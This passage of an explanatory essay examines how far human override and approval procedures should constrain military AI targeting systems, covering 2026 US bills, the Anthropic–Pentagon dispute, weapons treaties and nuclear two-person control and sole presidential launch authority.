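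The usual objection is that combat keeps producing situations unlike anything in a model's training data. Santoro replies that a single operator under extreme time pressure has no obvious advantage in those situations either. He thinks rules set calmly in advance help most in unfamiliar cases.

Those rules have to balance missed threats against false alarms. If the system attacks on weaker evidence, it will stop more bombers and kill more innocent drivers, and if it demands stronger evidence, it will do the reverse. The trade-off can be written with the same symbols as before, where *H* is the harm of a wrongful strike and *M* the cost of a missed one. If *p* is the probability that the van is hostile, attacking does less harm on average than holding fire when

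*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*).

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the system should attack only when the probability that the target is a threat is above 90%. An attack that passes this test could still be unlawful. The threshold depends on how much weight people give to each kind of harm, which is why Santoro calls the balance a design choice. He wants doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability to settle those weights, so that they don't vary with who is on shift.

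Santoro therefore gives people two main jobs. Before deployment they set the balance, and during operations they watch for signs that the system is failing, such as attacks drifting from the expected pattern. Operators do not second-guess individual targeting decisions. Engineers and procurement officers share accountability with commanders, and the penalties depend on whether someone made an honest mistake, was negligent or did wrong deliberately.

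This argument also weakens the case for a single commander. If last-minute judgement is so unreliable, the commander's judgement about the hospital is suspect too, and the block should stand. Santoro is mainly concerned with people correcting a system's choice of targets, but the same reasoning applied to overrides would remove the commander's discretion along with the second approver, and lead towards protections that nobody in the field can lift.

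The argument also depends on the operator having no more information than the system. In the hospital example, the commander has reports that the system lacks, and an approver could find out more. Nor is the choice only between a stressed soldier and a model, because a blocked weapon holds fire, which may give someone rested and better informed time to look. That person would know from the block that two parts of the system gave conflicting results for this building, which the designers could not have known when they set the balance.

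Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), point to research showing that people cannot actively supervise machines for long without added risk. They get bored or distracted, and often assume the system cannot fail. Leins and Kaspersen agree with Santoro that fast systems often leave no time to intervene, but that is a poor reason to rely on someone monitoring a screen all day. A blocked strike needs close attention for a limited time. A monitor looking for broad patterns could also easily miss a single hospital with an outdated listing.

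### Synthesized Command and Control

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University also think that final approval comes too late. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense in May 2026, they argue that algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets by the time anyone is asked to approve a strike, leaving that person few options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. Their proposal, SYNTHComm, would write the commander's intent into the software to limit every automated decision.

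The model resembles an audio filter, which lets some frequencies through and weakens others. Behaviour that should change slowly, such as following policy and the commander's aims, counts as low frequency. Quick reactions to local events count as high frequency. *A*(*f*) stands for the system's behaviour at frequency *f*, and *W*(*f*) for the weight that the rules give it. On the simplest reading, the behaviour that results is

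*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*).

A commander who wanted more caution near a town could reduce *W* at high frequencies, so that drones reacted less readily to a vehicle that suddenly appeared. The model is still a sketch. Annett and Giordano report no test of it, and they define *S*(*f*) as the system's actual behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. Weights also suit matters of degree better than prohibitions. A drone made 80% less likely to bomb a hospital could still bomb one, so a ban would have to work as a separate hard stop.

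A hard stop leaves the commander with the same problem as at the start of the example. The software is set to spare hospitals, but the commander now believes this one is empty. Someone has to decide whether to change the setting during the operation, and the May article offers no procedure for that.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, April 2026), an earlier version, came closer to providing one. Annett and Giordano included mandatory human checkpoints at defined levels of escalation, logs that others could audit, and deeper human involvement in high-risk situations. They also called passive monitoring insufficient for supervised systems and asked for enforced reviews. A blocked strike on a hospital would be an obvious place for a checkpoint, which could include a second approver.

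In the first part of the April article, Annett and Giordano warn that moving authority into design and authorisation spreads it across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to attribute the system's actions to anyone. Defenders of unity of command make a similar complaint about second signatures. The complaint applies more strongly to software that many people helped to design, because an override with two signatures at least leaves investigators with two names and a record of what each person approved.

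## The case for protections that no one in the field can override

Santoro's argument, applied to overrides, leads to protections with no exception procedure. A system built this way will not carry out a forbidden attack, no matter who asks or how many people agree. Somebody can still change the rule, but only from outside the operation, through new software or a decision in the capital, which normally takes days rather than minutes.

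The main advantage of giving officers in the field no override is that nobody can order or frighten them into using one. A two-person procedure can fail if both people are under the same pressure, as they may well be after a week of heavy losses. The drawback is that a mistaken block stays in place until someone far away corrects it. If the hospital in the example had such a block, the enemy could keep weapons in the empty building until the correction was made. Protections without exceptions therefore make most sense where any override would be unlawful.

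### Absolute and conditional protections

The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid soldiers to kill or wound an enemy who has laid down arms and surrendered. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, is in enemy hands, or is too badly wounded or sick to fight. As long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape, no military advantage makes an attack on them lawful. If two officers signed an override, the attack would still be a war crime, and both officers would be suspects.

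A hospital loses its protection only if people use it for acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its medical work, and only after they have failed to heed the warning described earlier. Treating wounded soldiers is not a harmful act, and neither is keeping rifles and ammunition that staff have taken from patients and not yet handed over. The hospital therefore stays protected if the crates hold those weapons, but may lose its protection if they hold mortar rounds for a nearby unit. Even then, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to patients. These questions belong in an override procedure because someone has to find out what is in the crates and whether anyone gave the warning.

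The law on monuments goes further by including an override procedure. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property lets a force attack a protected site if military necessity imperatively requires it. For sites on a special register, only an officer commanding a division or a larger force can establish that necessity, but the convention does not require a second signature.

| What the system protects | When the protection ends | What an override could properly settle |
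|---|---|---|
| A fighter who has surrendered | When he or she commits a hostile act or tries to escape | Nothing, while the surrender holds |
| A working hospital | After harmful use and an unheeded warning | Whether both conditions are met |
| A former hospital still on the list | When it stops being a hospital, though it remains a civilian building unless the enemy uses it | Whether the listing is out of date and what the building is for now |
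| A specially registered monument | In exceptional cases of unavoidable military necessity | Whether a sufficiently senior officer has found that necessity |

The override gate described earlier therefore fits the hospital and the monument. For surrender, the case for leaving the gate out is much stronger.

### When a machine misreads a surrender

The prohibition is absolute, but a machine can be wrong about whether someone is surrendering. It may mistake a soldier throwing a grenade for one raising both hands, or a sheet on a washing line for a white flag. Some fighters will also pretend to surrender in order to kill, although the laws of war forbid this as perfidy. A fixed rule is easier to exploit than a human guard because the enemy can experiment until they find a gesture that stops one drone, and the same gesture will probably stop every drone with the same software.

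False alarms could be common even with a good detector, because most fighters a drone sees are not surrendering. Suppose drones observe 1,000 fighters, of whom 20 are trying to surrender. The detector recognises 90% of real surrenders and wrongly reports one in 2% of the other cases. It would block 18 attacks correctly and about 20 by mistake, so more than half the blocked targets would still be fighting. These figures are invented, but they show why commanders would soon ask for a way to override the block.

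If an officer could watch the video and correct the machine's finding that an enemy is surrendering, the rule would formally stay absolute, but anyone who wanted to kill a surrendering enemy could report that the surrender wasn't genuine. The person best placed to contradict the report would be dead. A second approver can check a hospital's status because it changes slowly and the changes leave evidence. But a surrender may last a few seconds, and a second officer watching the same blurred video adds little.

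That difference in evidence is a better reason for refusing overrides than the fact that the rule is absolute. It suggests that when a person appears to be surrendering, an armed drone should hold fire until that person does something that ends the protection, such as shooting. The drone can often wait, since doing so may put only the drone at risk. Waiting is more dangerous when the person is 20 metres from friendly soldiers, but the block applies only to the drone, so the soldiers can still defend themselves with their rifles.

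A protection that no one can override still covers only the weapon it is built into. If a drone blocks an attack, its commander can call in mortars, which have no camera or software to block the fire. A ban on overrides also doesn't help when the system misses a surrender, because there is no block to override. An operator who sees the raised hands then has to veto the attack.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

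A supplier can insist on a protection that its own customer opposes. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. After the talks broke down in February 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The designation is mainly meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems.

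Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and kill people without human involvement. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. He was also concerned about surveillance, because AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and the law had not kept up.

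The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of doing either thing and that existing law and policy already set the limits. Its main objection was about authority, since elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military operations and a company does not. It did not want to ask a supplier's permission in the middle of a crisis.

The Pentagon's objection is strong against a supplier that can switch off a system during an operation, because an air defence crew cannot depend on software that a company might disable. The objection is weaker against a limit that the supplier states before the sale, because the armed forces can plan around it or buy something else. The White House's June 2026 memorandum against supplier interference does not distinguish between these cases.

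Anthropic's terms had one clear strength as a protection, which was that the company was outside the chain of command, so no commander could order it to agree or threaten its employees' careers. Their weakness was that the customer could leave, which it did. The terms were also narrow. Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the two disputed limits would not have stopped a person from ordering a strike on a listed hospital.

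A legislature can impose similar limits without letting a private company decide how a country fights. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Senator Chris Coons's office presented the bill as a response to Pentagon attempts to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

Four Senate bills take different approaches to exceptions. Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. In June, Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

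| Bill | Room for exceptions | Accountability and records |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | The Secretary of Defense may waive the ban on autonomous killing without appropriate human judgement, for one system and up to a year at a time | Written certification and notice to Congress |
| Coons and Reed | Only another statute may lift the prohibitions, but ten categories of weapon escape the review rules | Annual report to Congress |
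| Schiff | Some categories are exempt, including certain time-critical missile defences | A designated commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements |
| Kelly | Most design rules apply "to the maximum extent practicable" | Records of target data, the system's decision logic and operators' actions |

Slotkin's bill comes closest to separating absolute rules from conditional ones. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, and nobody could waive either ban. The secretary could grant a waiver for autonomous weapons only in "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security", and could not delegate that power. The secretary would also have to certify that the system produces results contrary to the commander's intent no more often than trained people doing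 the same job in the same conditions. A weapon that reliably carried out a commander's unlawful intent would still pass this test.

The waiver allows a type of weapon to be used for a year. It is an override only in a loose sense, because it does not authorize an individual attack that has been blocked. Still, it shows how one person in Washington can waive a protection that no one in the field can override.

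Coons and Reed would ban much the same uses. Their exempt categories include mines, unguided bombs and supervised defences against incoming salvos. The broadest covers any weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if the secretary finds after a review that it is safer and more reliable for the task than approved alternatives that humans continuously supervise. The secretary must notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption fails if any of them objects within 30 days. This works somewhat like a dual key shared by the Pentagon and Congress, except that silence counts as consent. The committees' veto might not survive in court, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot block executive action by a vote of one chamber. The exemptions do not lift the bans, so an exempt weapon would still need appropriate human judgement before it killed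 anyone.

The designated commander in Schiff's bill resembles the named responsible officer, but the bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. In a large campaign, this could be a general hundreds of kilometres away who answers for a whole class of strikes and has never heard of the hospital. The bill also requires the commander's independent review before a system takes "actions contravening applicable law". Read literally, this provision would let one officer review an unlawful attack and allow it to proceed. This is probably a drafting mistake, because another section forbids any use of AI that violates the law of armed conflict. It illustrates why an exception clause should not cover absolute and conditional rules together.

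Kelly's bill would require records that help investigators find out who lifted a block and what the screen showed at the time. It would also create a repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Units would have to report when a system selected a target contrary to the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired.

The Slotkin, Schiff and Kelly bills do not require a second person to agree to an attack or an override, and neither do the review, exemption and prohibition clauses in Coons and Reed's bill. Any joint approval they require comes long before an attack. Schiff's bill would require two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to jointly verify each system before development, and a slightly different trio to do so again before it enters service. According to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military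 AI Act Section by Section* (2026), her bill would let an under secretary or the vice chairman approve a high-consequence use alone. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice, but in extraordinary circumstances it could be notified up to 48 hours after the first use.

Two other proposals come closer to a second check on an individual target. Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for additional human review, as Just Security notes, though the reviewer would not necessarily have the power to refuse. In the House, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs proposed that for the first five years commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In the hospital example, the House proposal would require separate evidence, which one person could gather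 and judge. That evidence might expose an outdated map that two officers reading the same screen would both accept.

The annual defence bill was the proposal most likely to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, took much of its text from Coons and Reed. It bans using AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch, to conduct certain domestic surveillance, or to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Just Security considers this version stronger than Slotkin's bill because it has no waiver. Just Security's detailed summary mentions no requirement for two approvers.

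Even a ban without a waiver can be weakened if its main term, in this case "appropriate", is open to interpretation. The committee's text sorts systems into two levels of risk and specifies that commanders must be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force. But a secretary who wanted a particular weapon would not need a waiver if the Pentagon could decide that launching it already involved appropriate judgement. Under Slotkin's waiver, the secretary would at least have to tell Congress. The word "appropriate" may also explain why both parties accepted the ban. Slotkin, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, saw the ban's inclusion in the bill's base text as a sign of agreement on "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits".

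Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that these systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

The House version is less prescriptive about weapons but usefully broader in the AI it covers. Just Security reports that it would order an update of Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that supports or materially influences decisions to use force. That would include targeting software like the system blocking the hospital strike. The update would have to address human intervention and accountability, and it could include a rule on overrides but wouldn't have to.

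The ban on autonomous killing without appropriate judgement, with or without a waiver, was still a proposal on 3 December. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on 14 July, and the House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By 3 December negotiators had not released the text of a final deal. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that day towards passing the bill together with emergency government funding, as Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*.

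### Prohibition by treaty

A legislature can still make exceptions to a national law it wrote. Supporters of a treaty want states to give up that freedom as well. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch set out the terms sought by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it coordinated. The treaty would ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It would also ban weapons that pick out people from data such as weight, heat or sound. Other systems that select and attack targets would remain lawful as long as people kept meaningful control over their use.

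Human Rights Watch points to the treaties on chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which prohibit using these weapons "under any circumstances". It argues that a clear ban is easier to monitor and enforce, and creates a stigma that can influence even governments outside the treaty. States can also ban a weapon before anyone has used it in war, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. That ban still allowed lasers for surgery and for military use against equipment.

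These treaties mostly prohibit weapons rather than particular attacks. The mine ban, for example, covers mines that a victim sets off by stepping on them, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after looking at who is there. An equivalent rule for autonomous weapons would require human judgement in each decision to attack, but it would not settle whether the person making that decision may override a hospital listing.

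Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For all other autonomous weapons, the committee recommends limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use where civilians are present, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene.

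The Red Cross proposal would avoid much of the surrender problem. A weapon allowed to attack only vehicles and equipment does not have to determine whether a person on foot is surrendering, because it may not attack that person in either case. It would still have to distinguish people from objects, and a tank crew might still surrender by waving a white flag from the hatch. Armed forces would also have to give up autonomous attacks on infantry, which some of them want.

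Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the review conference due in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty, and both Russia and the United States have resisted binding rules. Supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans faced similar resistance and negotiated their treaties outside the convention. Those treaties were stricter, but several major military powers never joined them.

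The mine ban also shows that governments may abandon an absolute rule when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the danger from Russia. The treaty makes a departing state wait six months, and longer if it is at war when the six months end, so that no government can drop the rule in the middle of a conflict. Ukraine, already at war, instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Designers of a military system could copy the delay by letting changes to a locked protection take effect only after the current operation ends. Software can enforce a waiting period more firmly than a treaty can, but only if the commander who wants the change does not control the update.

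## How two-person control of nuclear weapons works and where it stops

An American missile crew cannot launch a nuclear weapon without codes from outside its bunker, and even with the codes no officer can launch one alone. People who want two-person control of military AI often cite this arrangement, and Torges draws on it. It strictly limits everyone who carries out an order to use nuclear weapons, but it does not limit the US president, who gives the order.

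### The two-person concept

The US Air Force calls its rule the two-person concept. According to *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the aim is to minimise and detect opportunities for a lone person to do something incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or a critical component. The rule covers maintenance crews and couriers as well as launch officers.

Two-person control requires two people who both know the safety requirements of the task and can promptly notice when the other does something wrong. A cook watching a technician work on a warhead would not qualify as the second person, because the cook couldn't tell a correct step from sabotage. Anyone who sees an unauthorised act must take immediate steps to stop it.

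Both people also need a certificate of reliability. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes the screening. Investigators look into the candidate's background for a security clearance, medical staff assess fitness, and officials check the personnel file and professional qualifications. In an interview, the candidate can disclose anything that might affect certification. Reviews continue for as long as the person does nuclear work, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses those duties. Two people with only interim certificates may not form a team.

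The Air Force also keeps some people off any team with access to a weapon because of what they know. They include people cleared for the Department of Energy's secrets about how to defeat a weapon's controls. By the same reasoning, an engineer who knows how to bypass an override gate should not be one of its approvers.

A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone with a weapon or critical component. A visitor without the right certificates needs an escort of two qualified people, and the guard at the entrance cannot serve as the second person for someone inside. It is a violation for a lone person to have the opportunity to tamper with something, even if they touch nothing. Some storage areas have two locks on every entrance, and no one person may be able to open both.

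Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), a commander may depart from a specific safety rule in an emergency and must report it as soon as practical. One commander can therefore sometimes set aside the two-person procedure, but no emergency allows anyone to use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. This difference closely resembles the earlier distinction between conditional and absolute protections.

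### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman III is the land-based part of the US nuclear force. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch control centres, with two officers on duty in each. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how an order reaches them. With some details from the Air Force's rules and general accounts of the crews' work, the sequence runs as follows:

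1. The president chooses a strike and proves his or her identity to a command centre, usually the one in the Pentagon, with a code from a plastic card.
2. The command centre sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles.
3. In each launch centre, the two officers open a safe with two locks. Each officer knows the combination to only one of them. Inside are sealed authenticators, which are cards with codes to compare with those in the message. Both officers must authenticate the order.
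4. The crew enters the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their targets, and then unlocks the missiles with the codes from the message.
5. At the set time, both officers turn their launch keys together. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, explains that US designers placed the two keys too far apart for one person to turn both in time.
6. The key turn counts as one vote from that crew. Two votes from the five crews launch the missiles.

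The missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them.

A single vote starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, during which other crews can notice the command and cancel it. If they don't, the launch goes ahead, so that the last crew to survive an attack could still retaliate. The U.S. Air Force normally requires at least two launch centres that can monitor each missile and inhibit its launch. If one centre can send a missile a launch command and no other can monitor and inhibit it, technicians must lock that missile's safety switch or pin its ignition system.

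When only one centre in a squadron is working normally, its crew must usually erase the launch codes and keep only the code that inhibits a launch. Its two officers can then stop a launch on their own but not start one. Arkin's scheme has a similar imbalance between vetoes and overrides.

The two-vote rule is a compromise between preventing a wrongful launch and making sure a valid order works. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017) calls this the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always be available to the president and must never go off by accident or without authority, but measures that help with one aim can harm the other.

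Some simple arithmetic shows the effect of the two votes. Let *q* be the chance that a crew wrongly votes to launch, and *r* the chance that a crew cannot or will not vote after a valid order. If the crews act independently, then

chance of a wrongful launch = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ − 5*q*(1 − *q*)⁴

chance that a valid order fails = *r*⁵ + 5*r*⁴(1 − *r*).

Suppose each of the five crews has a 1% chance of wrongly voting to launch and a 20% chance of failing to vote for a valid order. If a launch takes two votes, the chance of a wrongful launch is about one in 1,000, compared with nearly one in 20 if a single vote were enough. A valid order fails less than 1% of the time, but would fail about two-thirds of the time if all five crews had to vote. The 1% and 20% are invented, and the calculation leaves out the timer and the power to inhibit a launch. It also assumes that crews err independently, which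 would not hold if someone forged a message well enough to pass authentication, because all five crews would then accept it.

The same rule makes refusal less powerful. An officer who refuses to turn a key blocks that crew's vote, but Knight-Boyle points out that six of a squadron's ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm or launch the weapon without entering the right code.

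The United States adopted these locks because it had placed many weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft and missiles. In December 1960, members of Congress toured the bases and saw allied jets loaded with American bombs, in one case with a lone American sentry in charge. Harold Agnew, a physicist on the tour from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, promoted a coded lock that engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had been working on. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons assigned to NATO.

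The locks guard against a thief, an ally who seizes a weapon, and an American unit acting without orders. Other devices guard against accidents. For example, some weapons cannot detonate until sensors detect the acceleration and other forces of flight.

A two-person rule cannot stop two people who agree to break the rules together, but a code can if neither of them has it. But a code works for anyone who has it, and the lock will open even if the order makes no sense.

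Ballistic missile submarines long relied on their crews, rather than a code from outside, to prevent an unauthorised launch. A launch takes four officers, according to Knight-Boyle, but until 1997 some crews could still technically launch without such a code if they lost contact with their commanders. The Pentagon accepted that risk for decades because an enemy might destroy the command centres and leave nobody to send the code.

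Users can also weaken a lock they find inconvenient. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command kept the missiles' unlock codes at eight zeros until the 1970s because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised launches. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. Feaver describes a general "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about. Designers of an override gate should expect similar workarounds if approvals are slow. Officers might share credentials or enter a listed hospital under another name.

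### Dual keys between allies

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement. The two governments had agreed in 1958 that any launch would be a joint decision. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, while the US Air Force kept custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country alone could carry out a nuclear strike with a Thor.

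Canada's BOMARC anti-aircraft missiles carried nuclear warheads to destroy Soviet bombers, and a launch required both Canada and the United States to take part. Canadians operated 56 missiles at two bases, and American detachments guarded the warheads. The Canadian cabinet had disagreed over whether to accept the warheads, and the dispute helped bring down John Diefenbaker's government in February 1963. His successor, Lester Pearson, accepted them, and the first arrived at the end of that year. Canada retired the missiles in 1972.

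Air defence left little time for two governments to confer. According to Knight-Boyle, the commander of the joint US–Canadian air defence command had advance authority from the 1960s until 1992 to use low-yield nuclear weapons over either country. This authority applied only under severe conditions, and only after the commander had repeatedly tried to reach civilian leaders. A dual key at a missile site therefore does not guarantee that two governments will discuss each launch, because either may have consented in advance.

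Even so, a key gives an ally much more control than a promise to consult. In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that arrangement. When American bombers came to British bases in 1950, President Truman refused to give Prime Minister Clement Attlee a written commitment to consult. A later agreement made emergency use of the bases a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", which let Washington act alone if it thought it had to. NATO's guidelines of 1962 promised consultation "if time permits". A British officer with a Thor key, by contrast, could stop a launch even if Washington wanted it to go ahead.

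Allies still take part, but in a different form. At some allied bases, the U.S. Air Force lets foreign personnel join a two-person team if their country screens them to an equivalent standard. The United States keeps custody of the weapons until an authorised release. The foreign member is there to prevent tampering and does not decide for his or her government whether to use the weapon, so this is not a full dual key, even though the two team members belong to different armed forces.

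For an override, the equivalent of a dual key would be a second approver from another organisation, such as an allied force or a civilian ministry. A second approver does little good if both approvers rely on the same outdated list, just as the British and American officers who controlled a Thor missile could both have acted on the same false warning.

### When the safeguards failed

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for a flight to Louisiana, where the Air Force planned to retire them. All 12 should have had dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale Air Force Base the next day, and sat there for hours before a ground crew noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that the warheads were missing.

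Air Force investigators found that airmen had skipped several required checks and that respect for weapons-handling standards had declined at both bases. The Air Force relieved four senior officers of command, disciplined others and decertified a bomb wing from its wartime mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It also began putting placards on non-nuclear weapons to show their status.

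Many people had handled the missiles together, but those who loaded and flew them believed the warheads were dummies. The strict nuclear rules apply only if someone recognises a weapon as nuclear, so having a second person present was not enough to prevent the failure. An override gate would have the same weakness with a site like the Minab school if the list did not mark it as protected.

Launch crews have broken rules too. The two officers may take turns sleeping, but the U.S. Air Force requires both to stay awake if the blast door is unsecured. In October 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had twice that year caught crews with the door open while one officer slept. The other officer in each crew presumably knew, so the person who should have stopped the violation had taken part in it.

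A few months later, the Air Force found widespread cheating on proficiency tests at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. It implicated about 90 launch officers, some for cheating and others for knowing about it, and later removed nine commanders. Officers said they felt pressure to get perfect scores because their promotions depended on them. Two-person control assumes that each crew member knows the job well enough to catch the other's mistakes, and a test cannot show whether officers know the job that well if they share the answers.

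None of these incidents led to an unauthorised launch or a nuclear explosion, and the codes and other safeguards remained in place. The incidents are some evidence that several layers of protection work better than one. They provide little evidence of how well the second person performs, because unauthorised launch attempts are so rare that nobody can measure how often a crew would stop one.

### The president decides alone

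*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to order a nuclear attack from the ability to carry one out. The two-person rule divides the ability among several people, which makes it more likely that the weapons will be used only on the proper authority's order. In the United States, the president alone has the authority to give that order.

Truman claimed this power to restrain the military. In 1948 he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop an atomic bomb. As Soviet forces grew, speed became the main argument for leaving the decision to one person. Knight-Boyle cites estimates that a president would have less than ten minutes to respond to a warning of a large missile attack.

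Launch officers in bunkers can confirm that an order is authentic, but they have almost no way to tell whether it is lawful or sensible. They do not know why the president gave it or whether an enemy has attacked. They have to assume that senior officers raised any objections before passing the order on.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him, though he had not refused an order. His superiors held that a launch officer had no need to know the answer. Their position follows from how the system works, because if every crew judged the president's reasons, crews could not be relied on to carry out a valid order.

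Senators returned to the problem at a hearing in November 2017, while President Trump and North Korea were exchanging threats. One witness was Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. He testified that the military must refuse an illegal order (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, hearing record published 2019). He said that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have told the president he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

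Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said that if a commander refused an order to attack, the president could tell the defense secretary to order the commander to comply, and could replace either of them if they refused. McKeon thought this would cause a constitutional crisis. A refusal by either might therefore delay an attack, but the commander would have no lasting power to stop it.

Feaver told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that much depends on whether the president or the military initiates the call. If officers report incoming missiles, the president has minutes to decide, and they will probably carry out a launch order. If an angry president calls without warning, the order needs the cooperation of many people, who would ask questions and slow it down. Knight-Boyle is more worried about a president who acts erratically during a war, when the military would already expect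 to consider nuclear options and a legal argument for using them would be easier to make.

At the same hearing, Senator Tom Udall said that the president was the only exception to the two-person concept in the nuclear chain of command. He asked whether the vice president, for example, should also have to approve a first strike. McKeon doubted that it was wise to dilute the president's authority as commander in chief, and Feaver warned against weakening deterrence. Both expected a president to consult advisers in practice, but the president does not need their approval.

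Knight-Boyle rejects general proposals for a second approver on several grounds. A veto over the commander in chief might be unconstitutional. The usual candidate, the defense secretary, is unelected and owes the job to the president. The second person might also be dead or unreachable during an attack, or might disagree, leaving the country unable to respond.

The last objection is strong for retaliation but much weaker for a first strike that the president has days to consider. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that, unless the country is under attack, the defense secretary must certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. Knight-Boyle replies that officials could waste time arguing over whether an attack had begun. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, and that only eliminating the weapons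 would end its dangers.

### States that share the decision

Other nuclear-armed states make decisions about using nuclear weapons differently, although many details are secret. Lewis and Tertrais find that governments led by a prime minister tend to expect a collective decision, even where the law gives one person the final say. They put Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel in this group. France and Russia are closer to the American model. China's decisions were thought to be more collective, but that may have changed under Xi Jinping. Little is known about North Korea.

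Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries consider states that decide collectively less likely to retaliate. If they are right, the deterrence argument for leaving the launch decision to one president is weaker than its supporters claim. The evidence is limited, however, because no enemy has tested any of these systems with a nuclear attack. They suggest requiring the US president, if time allows, to hear from the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, none of whom would have a veto.

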